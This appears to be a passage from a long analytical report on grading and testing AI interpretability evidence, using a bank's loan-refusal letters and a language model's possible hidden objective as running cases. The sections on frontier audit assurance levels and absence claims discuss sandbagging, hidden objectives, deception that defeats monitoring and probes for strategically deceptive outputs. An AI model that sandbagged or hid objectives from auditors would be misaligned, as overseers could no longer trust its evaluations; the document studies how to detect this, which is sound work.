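The draft standard's weakness is that it checks whether an explanation is present without including a test of whether it is faithful. A loan system with a "why was I refused?" button could reach level 3 for users even if the button gave false reasons. The draft standard defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision, so a strict assessor would reject a false reason, but would need a faithfulness test to find out that it was false. Language models make this problem worse,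 because a developer could fill the investigators' log with the model's written reasoning and appear to satisfy level 4, whether or not that reasoning matched the computation.

A grade for a whole system also hides variation within it. The reasons might be accurate for salaried applicants but inaccurate for self-employed ones, whose income the model handles differently.

### Grading the method

Testing a method once and reusing the result would save a lot of work. If researchers had shown how well SHAP performs under known conditions, each bank would not need to test it from scratch. NASA's technology readiness levels provide this kind of record for technologies, on a nine-level scale from observed basic principles to a system proven in operation. The European Commission and defence agencies adopted the scale for funding and purchasing decisions.

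NASA's readiness scale suits AI less well than spacecraft. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, explain that NASA designed it for deterministic hardware and software, whereas an AI system depends on its data and may degrade unpredictably once it leaves the laboratory. In 2022 Lavin and colleagues published a version for machine learning with ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. Reviewers from several disciplines must approve each step up, and a project can drop back when its developers rework a component. Vasquez and colleagues merged this version with a European adaptation of NASA's scale and a third framework concerned mainly with data. Their nine levels keep NASA's numbering.

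| Level | Evidence needed | Level in the Lavin version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Principles, but no experiment | 0 |
| 2 | Exploratory experiments on sample or synthetic data | 1 |
| 3 | Proof of principle on benchmarks, with defined metrics | 2 |
| 4 | Components working together in a controlled environment | 3 |
| 5 | Validation on real, representative data | 4 |
| 6 | Demonstration inside a larger workflow | 5 |
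| 7 | Prototype running in the real setting, such as a pilot | 6–7 |
| 8 | Complete system, verified and qualified or certified | 8 |
| 9 | Sustained operation with monitoring and maintenance | 9 |

RAIL is a classifier that assigns one of these levels from a written description. A language model proposes a level, *ℓ*, based on the most realistic setting in which the work has demonstrably functioned. Six others each look for gaps in one area: the specification, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the algorithm. Each returns a cap, *c*, of 9 if it finds no gap and 6 or 4 if it finds one, depending on severity. An ordinary program then computes

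level = min(*ℓ*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *ρ*)

where *ρ* is 7 for an application in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A last language model reviews the result and may lower it but never raise it. One thesis in the trial described an image-analysis model that anyone could use online, which suggested level 7. An explicit gap capped it at 4, so it got 4.

Several of these rules would work for interpretability evidence:

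- The weakest essential part sets the level of the whole. If the attribution scores are sound but the software that turns them into letters is an untested prototype, the letters get the prototype's level.
- Plans and ambitions do not count.
- Maturity does not carry over from bought-in parts, so a bank cannot claim level 9 because other firms have used SHAP for years.
- If the evidence fits two neighbouring levels, the lower one applies.
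- Evidence from a narrow setting earns a broad claim only the level it can support for that broad claim.

RAIL's rule on missing information would have to change. It treats omissions as neutral and applies a cap only when the description contains an explicit gap. This is reasonable for sorting research summaries, but in certification it would reward a vendor for leaving its faithfulness tests out of the file.

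Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten graduate theses, which received an average level of 4.5. A single language model using the European adaptation gave the same theses an average of 6.2. It assigned level 7, a prototype in real operation, to a thesis that had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera. RAIL is clearly stricter, but we don't know whether it is more accurate, because no experts had graded the theses. RAIL also does not include interpretability among its six areas.

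Even a perfect record for a method would provide little evidence about a particular result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on circuit discovery, the search for the components that carry out one behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, and its task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, taking every option from a published implementation, and converted each resulting circuit into the kind of statement a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU AI Act. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. Compared in pairs, these statements disagreed 73.2% of the time, and the most common one accounted for only 41.1% of the results. When the most influential choice was fixed, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

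This evidence comes from one small model and one task, and the disagreement might be lower elsewhere. But two competent analysts making defensible choices could have used the same tool on the same system and filed contradictory documents, and a certificate for the tool would have covered both.

### Grading the audit

A level can also describe how thoroughly an outsider investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level expresses the auditor's confidence in a conclusion, whether good or bad, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

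| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | What can escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, and a little non-public information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, internal documents, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
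| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

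When a developer claims that a language model has no hidden objective, the AALs help show what an audit could have missed. An AAL-1 auditor sees only the model's responses and takes most of the company's statements on trust. An AAL-2 auditor has some access to the model's internals and can use it to investigate sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. Audits include comprehensive interpretability research only at AAL-3.

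But access does not guarantee a good measurement. An auditor with the weights and two years to study them could still train a probe that only picks up the text the model is reading. A high AAL makes it less likely that the company deceived the auditor, but it does not show that the auditor's methods could have detected a hidden objective. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

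Two practices from the AAL framework are worth copying at any level. In the sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor states how long the evaluation lasted and what access it used. Each certificate would also be tied to conditions such as the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the model, and downgraded automatically when one of those changes materially.

### Grading the claim

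In each of these schemes, someone checks a feature, a procedure or a tool, and the grade then covers much more than they checked. The remedy is to attach the level to one claim in one context of use, meaning the system version, task, population and decision to which the claim applies. The bank's claim about its letters and a claim that the model treats men and women alike would each get their own level, and the two levels would probably differ.

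Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from medicine in their case for auditing interpretability research. Methodologists and clinicians together developed the GRADE framework to rate the quality and certainty of medical evidence. A doctor can use it to learn that the evidence for a drug is strong for one outcome and weak for another, a difference that a single grade for the drug would hide.

A grade for a claim can still mislead if the claim covers only easy cases. A vendor could test its explanations only on salaried applicants with long credit histories, earn a high level honestly, and advertise the level without the restriction. Anyone who publishes the level should therefore have to publish the claim beside it, and buyers should check that the claim covers the duty they have to meet. Grading each claim is also expensive. A bank with three loan products, two model versions for each product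 and four claims about each version would need 24 assessments. Grades for organisations could reduce the cost, because a regulator might reasonably let a bank with proven procedures do more of its own testing.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a readiness scale specifically for interpretability. The closest is an appendix in which Lan and colleagues sketch grades from A to E for individual claims. They caution against adopting or trusting an auditing system before testing and refining it in practice. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating mechanistic claims, but these are not successive levels. The 2025 ISO/IEC explainability specification describes methods without ranking them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on military systems, makes adequate transparency one consideration in a wider readiness assessment.

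*AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025) comes close in format. The scorecard, which the AI company Aiceberg contributed to the Cloud Security Alliance's website, rates types of model from 1 to 5 on five qualities and averages the results. Transformers get 2.6 and large language models get 3.0, although nearly all large language models are transformers. Large language models score 5 for being easy to read and 5 for being easy to question, which offsets a 2 for faithfulness and a 1 for consistency. Under RAIL's rule that the weakest part sets the level, they would get 1. The scorecard also doesn't specify a claim or a context of use, so a bank could not use it to decide whether a particular explanation was good enough for a refusal letter.

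### Claims that outputs can and cannot settle

The kind of claim limits how well any evidence can support it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) separates decomposable claims from absence claims. Decomposable claims include limits on bias, robustness to specified changes, and narrow limits on what a model can do. Testers can break such a claim into cases, run them and count the failures, so they often need only the model's outputs.

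Suppose the bank claims that rounding an applicant's income to the nearest hundred dollars changes fewer than one decision in a thousand. It draws *n* past applications at random, rounds the incomes, and sees no decision change. If the true rate of changes were *p*, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the bank tests 3,000 applications and sees no changes, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand for applicants like those in its sample.

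This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, so the developer cannot use it to rule out a hidden objective. More tests of the same kind don't help, so Seth and Sankarapu conclude that a claim that such an objective is absent needs evidence from inside the model.

Some claims fall between the two. The bank can measure from outputs alone whether men and women with similar finances get similar decisions. It is harder to establish whether the network infers gender from other facts and relies on it, because gender is not an input that the bank can switch to see whether the decision changes. The bank has one advantage over the developer, in that it has no reason to expect its loan model to behave differently in tests.

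One objection is that methods for looking inside models are too immature to supply the missing evidence. Researchers still cannot cleanly separate the features of large networks, and in several studies sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. Google DeepMind's researchers have shifted from reverse-engineering whole networks to more modest, practical goals. If regulators demanded this evidence now, companies would spend heavily on results that might not mean much.

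Seth and Sankarapu accept most of this. They propose voluntary pilots rather than a legal mandate, and argue that narrow evidence for specific claims is already feasible when a developer cooperates. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also address the objection that internal evidence could give the same false comfort as behavioural tests while looking more scientific. They would require agreement between three kinds of evidence: a probe, an intervention on the model's components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. If the pilots still fail, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

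The reply is a good argument for continuing to develop these methods, but it does not show that they can certify an absence. The probes did well at recognising deceptive responses that researchers could label, but a developer searching for an unknown objective has no labels. Seth and Sankarapu's own pilot avoids this problem by accepting only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", where an outside verifier can decide each case. Their example is a model that refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim "the model has no hidden objective" does not fit this form, so their point about narrowing the claims already applies. A regulator who wants assurance about hidden objectives would do better to specify what search the developer must carry out and how well that search must perform on cases with known answers.

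### How to word a claim

The claim "the model is explainable" is useless because no test result could contradict it. The bank has to decide who needs the explanation, what it should get right and how anyone would notice if it were wrong. The table below shows these choices for both cases. All details and figures are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Loan model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | The model is explainable | The model has no hidden objective |
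| System version | Version 4.2, as the bank runs it | The version the developer plans to release |
| Task and population | Personal loan applications that the model refuses, including those from self-employed people | Coding and research tasks inside the developer's company |
| Decision that depends on it | Sending letters without a manual check | Allowing staff to use the model as an agent |
| Property | No factor missing from the letter lowered the score more than a factor in it | A search that finds planted objectives in test models finds none in this model |
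| Measurement | Reset each factor to the average for applicants who narrowly passed, then recompute the score | Investigators search a mixed set of models without knowing which ones have planted objectives |
| Pass mark | 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen letters | At least 9 of 10 planted objectives found, and nothing suspicious in the release version |
| Claim lapses when | The bank retrains the model, changes the letter or adds a loan product | The developer trains the model further or gives it new tools |

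The bank's claim has to include the measurement. The choice of average can change the reasons, so a bank that left it open could pick whichever average made its letters look accurate. The decision also matters, because a 5% error rate may be tolerable if a loan officer reads every letter before it goes out but too high if nobody does.

Verbs need the same care. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) includes a pilot study comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks evidence from association through intervention to counterfactuals, and gives examples of papers whose wording is at least one rung above their method. For the loan model, a successful probe supports saying that the network *contains* information about gender, but only an intervention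 supports saying that it *uses* that information. To say that a particular woman would have got the loan if she had been a man, the bank must also work out which of her other details would have been different.

The reworded claim about hidden objectives is weaker than the original because it describes only a search and its result. How much reassurance it gives depends on how closely real hidden objectives resemble planted ones. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the model has a hidden objective at 10%, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find 90% of real objectives, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1%. If it would find only half of them, the chance is still about 5%. The developer cannot determine from tests on planted objectives alone which of these figures is closer to the truth.

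## Testing explanations that score the inputs to a decision

The bank's claim about its refusal letters depends on feature attribution, which scores the inputs to a decision. This is the most common kind of evidence in credit, insurance and medical imaging. In credit and insurance the inputs are facts about a person, while in medical imaging they are pixels, and the scores form a heatmap over the scan. Shapley values and LIME are the best-known methods for tabular data. Both produce precise-looking numbers that depend heavily on choices the analyst made beforehand.

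### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among the people who ran it up. In a loan model, the inputs take the place of the people, and the gap between the applicant's score and a reference score takes the place of the cost. The analyst puts the inputs in some order, reveals the applicant's values to the model one at a time, and notes how far each one moves the output. An input's Shapley value is its average movement over all possible orders:

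*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*N* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every subset *S* that leaves out input *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in the output when *i* is added to *S*.

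The method is appealing partly because, once *v* is fixed, it is the only way of dividing the gap that satisfies a short list of reasonable properties, known as axioms. The scores must add up to the whole gap, an input that never makes a difference must get zero, and two interchangeable inputs must get equal scores. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that analysts fix *v* in different ways and get very different results. A model cannot run with an input missing, so analysts have to substitute a value. The baseline variant uses the values of one reference applicant. The marginal variant draws values from other applicants at random and averages the results. The conditional variant draws only on applicants who match this one on the inputs already revealed. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes the marginal variant as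 "true to the model" and the conditional one as "true to the data".

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating 2ⁿ subsets of *n* inputs, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs. TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit. For other models, KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets, so two runs can differ slightly.

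### The same income counted twice

Suppose a model's output is 10 times income, and the data also contain an exact copy of income that the model ignores. An applicant's income is one unit above the mean, so the output is 10 above average. The two variants disagree about what the copy reveals on its own:

| Inputs known | Output above average, marginal | Output above average, conditional |
|---|---|---|
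| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 10 | 10 |
| Copy only | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In the marginal variant, income is still drawn at random when the copy is known, so the expected output stays at the average. In the conditional variant, knowing the copy also determines income, which raises the expected output to 10. The two inputs can be added in two orders, and each score is the average over both. The marginal score for income is ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 0) = 10, and the copy gets 0. The conditional score for income is ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 5, and the copy also gets 5.

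Both results satisfy the axioms, but for the conditional variant the axioms apply to *v*, not the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear diabetes model that used only three of its ten inputs. The conditional variant gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that someone checking for fairness could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden input. However, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) argues that sharing credit among correlated inputs may help to detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through a substitute.

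For a refused applicant one unit below the mean, the signs flip. If missed payments also lowered the score by 7, the marginal variant would rank low income (−10) as the main reason, followed by missed payments (−7), while the conditional variant would rank missed payments (−7) ahead of income and its copy (−5 each). The main reason given in the applicant's letter would therefore depend on the variant used, even with the same model and application.

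The marginal variant suits a US refusal letter better, because the letter must name factors the model actually scored. But it runs the model on applicants who could not exist, such as one whose income is high in one input and low in an exact copy of that input, and a complex model may behave oddly there. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that current advice for tabular data is to use the marginal variant by default and discuss the conditional one where inputs are structurally related. A bank can delete exact copies before training, but some overlap will remain between inputs such as age, time with the bank and account balance.

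The analyst also chooses which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) gives an example in which two inputs rank equally when the analyst explains a linear score, but not when the analyst explains the probability calculated from it. A report that describes its method only as "SHAP values" therefore omits most of the information an assessor needs.

### LIME

LIME explains one decision by fitting a simple model to the complex one near that decision. To explain a refused loan application, the software creates many altered versions of it and runs each one through the loan model to get a score. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the explanation. The fit usually includes a penalty that keeps the formula short.

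The coefficients depend on how the analyst alters the application and how quickly the weights fall with distance. KernelSHAP uses the same regression with no penalty and a particular set of weights that makes it produce Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't have the Shapley guarantees. The sample also has to be large enough. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) used 3,000 altered versions per case on tabular data, after checking that more would not change the scores much.

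### Removing the inputs with the highest scores

If an attribution is faithful, changing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output most. The deletion test replaces inputs with neutral values, starting with the highest-scoring one, and plots the output after each step. A steep fall is a good result. The insertion test starts from a neutral case and adds the inputs back in the same order, so a steep rise is a good result. Both tests need only the model's outputs, so a bank can run them on a vendor's model.

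The result of a deletion test depends on which neutral value replaces the deleted inputs. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods, using an image classifier and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed depending on whether the replacement was a black patch, an average colour or random noise. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, replacing inputs with zeros favours a different group of methods than adding noise does. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from natural ones. None of the standard replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. A developer of a medical imaging system could therefore pick the replacement that makes its heatmaps look best.

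Another pair of measures tests a short list of reasons, such as the ones in a refusal letter. Comprehensiveness removes the listed inputs and measures how far the support for the decision falls, so a large fall is good. Sufficiency keeps only the listed inputs, and a small fall is good. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has both missed payments and high debts, and also anyone who has both a low income and a short employment history. One applicant has all four problems:

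| Reasons in the letter | Only these problems remain | Only these problems are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debts | Still refused (good) | Still refused (bad) |
| Missed payments and low income | Approved (bad) | Approved (good) |

The first letter, which gives a complete ground for refusal, scores better on sufficiency, while the second, which identifies what the applicant needs to fix, scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity).

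To measure infidelity, the tester nudges the inputs, uses the scores to predict how far the output will move, and averages the squared error. In the duplicated-income example, a nudge of half a unit to income alone moves the output by 5. The scores of 10 and 0 predict this exactly, while the scores of 5 and 5 predict only 2.5. But if the tester moves income and its copy together, as they would move in real data, both sets of scores predict 5 and look perfect.

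Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithfulness" leaves several choices open and that whoever picks a measure has to justify it based on the setting. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in refusal letters. The procedure ranks possible letters by their average baseline Shapley contribution. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but not others.

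All of these tests can feed the model unnatural inputs, so the output may fall only because the inputs are unnatural. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by deleting the top-ranked inputs from the whole dataset, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy it loses compared with deleting inputs at random. But the new model may get the same information from other inputs. If the bank deleted income and retrained, the new model would use the copy and lose no accuracy. Income would seem unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. ROAR is therefore better evidence about the data than about the model that refused the applicant. It also needs a full retraining for every point on the curve, which a bank can't do with a model it only rents.

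In medical imaging, developers also compare heatmaps with outlines that radiologists drew. Sarpong and Commey note that this confuses plausibility with faithfulness. If the model relies on something outside the outline, a heatmap that stays inside it will score well even though it is wrong.

### Small changes and scrambled models

Two applicants whose incomes differ by ten dollars should normally get the same reasons. The max-sensitivity test makes small changes to a case, up to a set size, and records the largest resulting change in the attribution scores. A large value suggests that rounding or a typing error could alter the reasons in the letter. However, a method that gave every applicant the same scores would get a perfect result, so a small value is only weak evidence that a method is good. Some instability may also accurately reflect the model. If the model applies a sharp cut-off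 at a certain income, applicants on either side of it should get different reasons.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of whether a heatmap explanation depends on the model at all. The first replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, in some runs layer by layer starting from the output, and recomputes the heatmaps. The second shuffles the labels in the training data, trains a new model until it has memorised them, and compares its heatmaps with the originals. If the heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the model is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

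Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, failed the test. Their heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of the network had been randomised, the pattern of positive and negative scores in its heatmap was unrelated to the original, but a bird was still visible, so an assessor looking at the picture could easily have accepted it.

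Passing the randomisation check shows only that a method responds to the model, and the method may still misdescribe it. Failing is also less decisive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check in which the image contains several objects and only one determines the label. The evidence table in Sarpong and Commey's survey has no randomisation results for KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP or LIME, so a lender should run the check on its own model or ask the vendor to do so.

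### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues studied how often attribution methods contradict one another in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

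The team then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. They measured whether two methods picked the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with 20 inputs, and stronger still on news text, where most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top words in the same positions. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, but Integrated Gradients and a related method, SmoothGrad, had one of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

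In a separate online study, 14 participants said they had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, five had no method, and only two used a measure such as fidelity. Participants who had to pick between conflicting explanations chose KernelSHAP most often, sometimes because it was newer or more common for tabular data.

Sarpong and Commey object that many of these comparisons are unfair. Two methods that use different reference cases or different stand-ins for missing inputs measure different things, so their disagreement is not evidence about the model. Sarpong and Commey are right about the mathematics, but a lender still has to send one letter giving its reasons. If those reasons depend on the reference case or stand-ins the lender chose, it should be able to explain that choice.

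### What no attribution method can deliver

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a high score for income can be worthless as evidence that raising the applicant's income would raise the output. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that are complete (the scores add up to the gap from the reference) and linear (an input that acts independently of the others gets the score it would get alone). Under these methods, a sufficiently flexible model can combine any score with any behaviour near the applicant, because the score also depends on how the model treats people far from this applicant.

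The theorem therefore limits any test that uses only the scores to decide, for example, whether more income would help or hurt. If the test is guaranteed to recognise "help" with probability *p*, its guaranteed probability of recognising "hurt" is at most 1 − *p*. Guessing at random, without using the model, could do equally well. The theorem does not apply to simple models such as a one-page points table. Attribution may still work on particular complex models, but nobody can assume so without further evidence.

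Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and examined 20 cases per network. They checked whether attribution scores could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responds to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

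The proposed alternative is to change the input many times and watch the output. For ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations would catch over 90% of cases where the output responds, with no false alarms. For a loan model, this takes little computation. The bank already tests its claim about its letters in roughly this way, by resetting each factor and recomputing the score. But the applicant with four problems stays refused whichever one the bank fixes, so resetting one factor at a time would find nothing. The bank should also reset all the factors in the letter together.

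A second impossibility result concerns retraining. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. This is because two equally good models can rely on the same pair of inputs in opposite proportions, so a ranking that is right for one is wrong for the other. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but meant reporting some inputs as tied.

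Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model whose top factor alternates between income and the ratio of debt to income, and they conclude that a refusal letter could change with the random seed. However, their theorem is about a model's overall ranking of factors, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for the score they received from one particular model. Averaging over 25 models that the bank never used would make the letter more stable but possibly less true. The theorem matters more for documentation of the factors a model relies on in general, which may be out of date after retraining even if the model's accuracy has not changed.

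### Newer benchmarks and the toolkits

Recent results are more mixed than the theorems suggest. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP across many models that predict California house prices about equally well. SHAP's rank-based faithfulness score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66, where a random attribution scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This is far better than chance on every model, but a lender would be reluctant to rely on a score of about 0.6 to rank the four main reasons for a decision about a customer.

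Quantus and OpenXAI are open-source toolkits that calculate many of these measures. OpenXAI also supplies datasets and trained models so researchers can compare methods on the same cases. Sarpong and Commey recommend Quantus as a reference implementation, which at least removes differences between researchers' own versions of the code. Neither toolkit can establish which measure is right. According to the research that Sarpong and Commey review, the method that ranks highest on one faithfulness measure often ranks lowest on another, and some measures depend strongly on settings that their inventors did not document. The reversals that Shanklin and colleagues proved show that better software cannot remove this disagreement.

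*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark built from unit tests, explains that without known correct attributions, most measures show only roughly how a method compares with its competitors. A method that scores best of six on infidelity may therefore still be poor. A vendor can also make almost any method look good by running thirty measures and reporting the three best, so the assessor needs to know which measures the vendor chose before seeing the results.

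### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models people can read directly for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, partly because a separate explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that on structured data with meaningful inputs, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes. Ramachandram and colleagues advise developers to prefer readable models wherever performance allows, and suggest rule-based models for scoring financial risk.

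The usual reply is that complex models, such as deep neural networks, are often more accurate than simpler ones. Krishna and colleagues give this as the reason people want to explain complex models. Their own experiments on tabular data offer little support for this claim in credit. On the German credit data, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, classified 74% of test applicants correctly, compared with 70% for the neural network, 69% for boosted trees and 75% for a random forest. The random forest's lead over logistic regression amounts to two of the 200 test applicants. On the criminal-justice data, logistic regression and the neural network tied at 84%. These datasets are small, and a lender with millions of records might gain more from a complex model.

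The reply is much stronger in medical imaging, where nobody can write a points table for pixels and a less accurate model could miss tumours. Readable models can also be ambiguous. If the data include an exact copy of income, a formula that gives income 10 points per unit will score every real applicant the same as one that gives income and its copy 5 points per unit each, but the two points tables suggest different reasons. Anyone who reads the table can at least see the problem. For ordinary consumer credit, a bank that prefers an opaque model should have to show how much more accurate it is than the best readable model on the bank's own applicants.

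### What to demand from an attribution report

An attribution report can show no sign of bias even when the model is biased, so an assessor should never accept one as proof that a model is fair. To serve as evidence of the reasons behind decisions, the report needs enough detail for someone else to recompute and challenge the scores. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which the table below condenses and applies to the loan model. The last three rows, which no regulator has endorsed, are additions for letters that people will rely on.

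| The report must state | For the loan model | Send it back if |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Version 4.2, approval score before conversion to a probability | It names only the method |
| What counts as an input | 30 factors, with strongly overlapping ones listed | Near-copies appear as separate reasons |
| The reference cases, the stand-in for missing inputs and the axioms that hold | Applicants who narrowly passed, marginal variant | It says only "SHAP, default settings" |
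| Sample sizes, random seeds and variation between runs | Main reasons unchanged in repeated runs | The vendor ran it once |
| A randomisation check | Scores change when the vendor shuffles the training labels | Scores stay nearly the same |
| One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity and max-sensitivity, with the size of the changes | The vendor chose the measures after seeing the results |
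| Known weaknesses in this setting | Correlated inputs, unrealistic combinations | The section is empty or generic |
| A direct test on real letters | Resetting the listed factors, singly and together, changes the score as the letter implies | The only evidence is the attribution method's own output |
| The effect of other defensible choices | Share of letters whose main reason changes under the conditional variant or another reference group | The vendor tried only one set of choices |
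| A comparison with a readable model | Accuracy of the best points table on the same applicants | Nobody built one |

The result in the ninth row will often be a problem for the bank. If the main reason changes in 2% of letters, the bank can review those cases by hand. If it changes in 30%, the bank has to either show why its choice of variant and reference group fits the legal duty better than the alternatives, or merge the overlapping inputs and retrain the model.

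## Testing claims about what happens inside a model

Attribution scores relate a model's inputs to its output, but some claims concern the computation in between. The bank may want to show that its network doesn't infer applicants' gender and use it. A developer may claim to know which components make its language model refuse dangerous requests. Testing either claim requires intervening inside the network, and the resulting scores depend heavily on how the analyst does so.

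### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching, which overwrites the activations of one part of a network, usually with values from a different input. Researchers often practise on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores the model gives the two names. Suppose it is 3.0.
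2. Run the model on an altered sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so that "John" is the right answer, and save the activations of every component.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
4. Measure the preference for "Mary" again. If it has fallen to 1.0, the component's effect on this sentence is 2.0.
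5. Repeat this for other components and many other pairs of sentences, and average the effects.

For a set of components *S*, an input *x* and a score *M*, the effect is

*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x* with *S* overwritten)

The analyst can also start from the altered sentence and restore a component's original activations. This tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back, whereas overwriting tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour.

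The altered input largely determines what the experiment measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the analyst replaces a name with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. The bank's problem is harder, because testing for gender requires pairs of applications that differ only in what the network infers about gender. The network makes that inference from other inputs, such as gaps in employment, which may affect the score in their own right. If patching changes the score, the bank can't easily tell whether the inferred gender or the employment gap was responsible.

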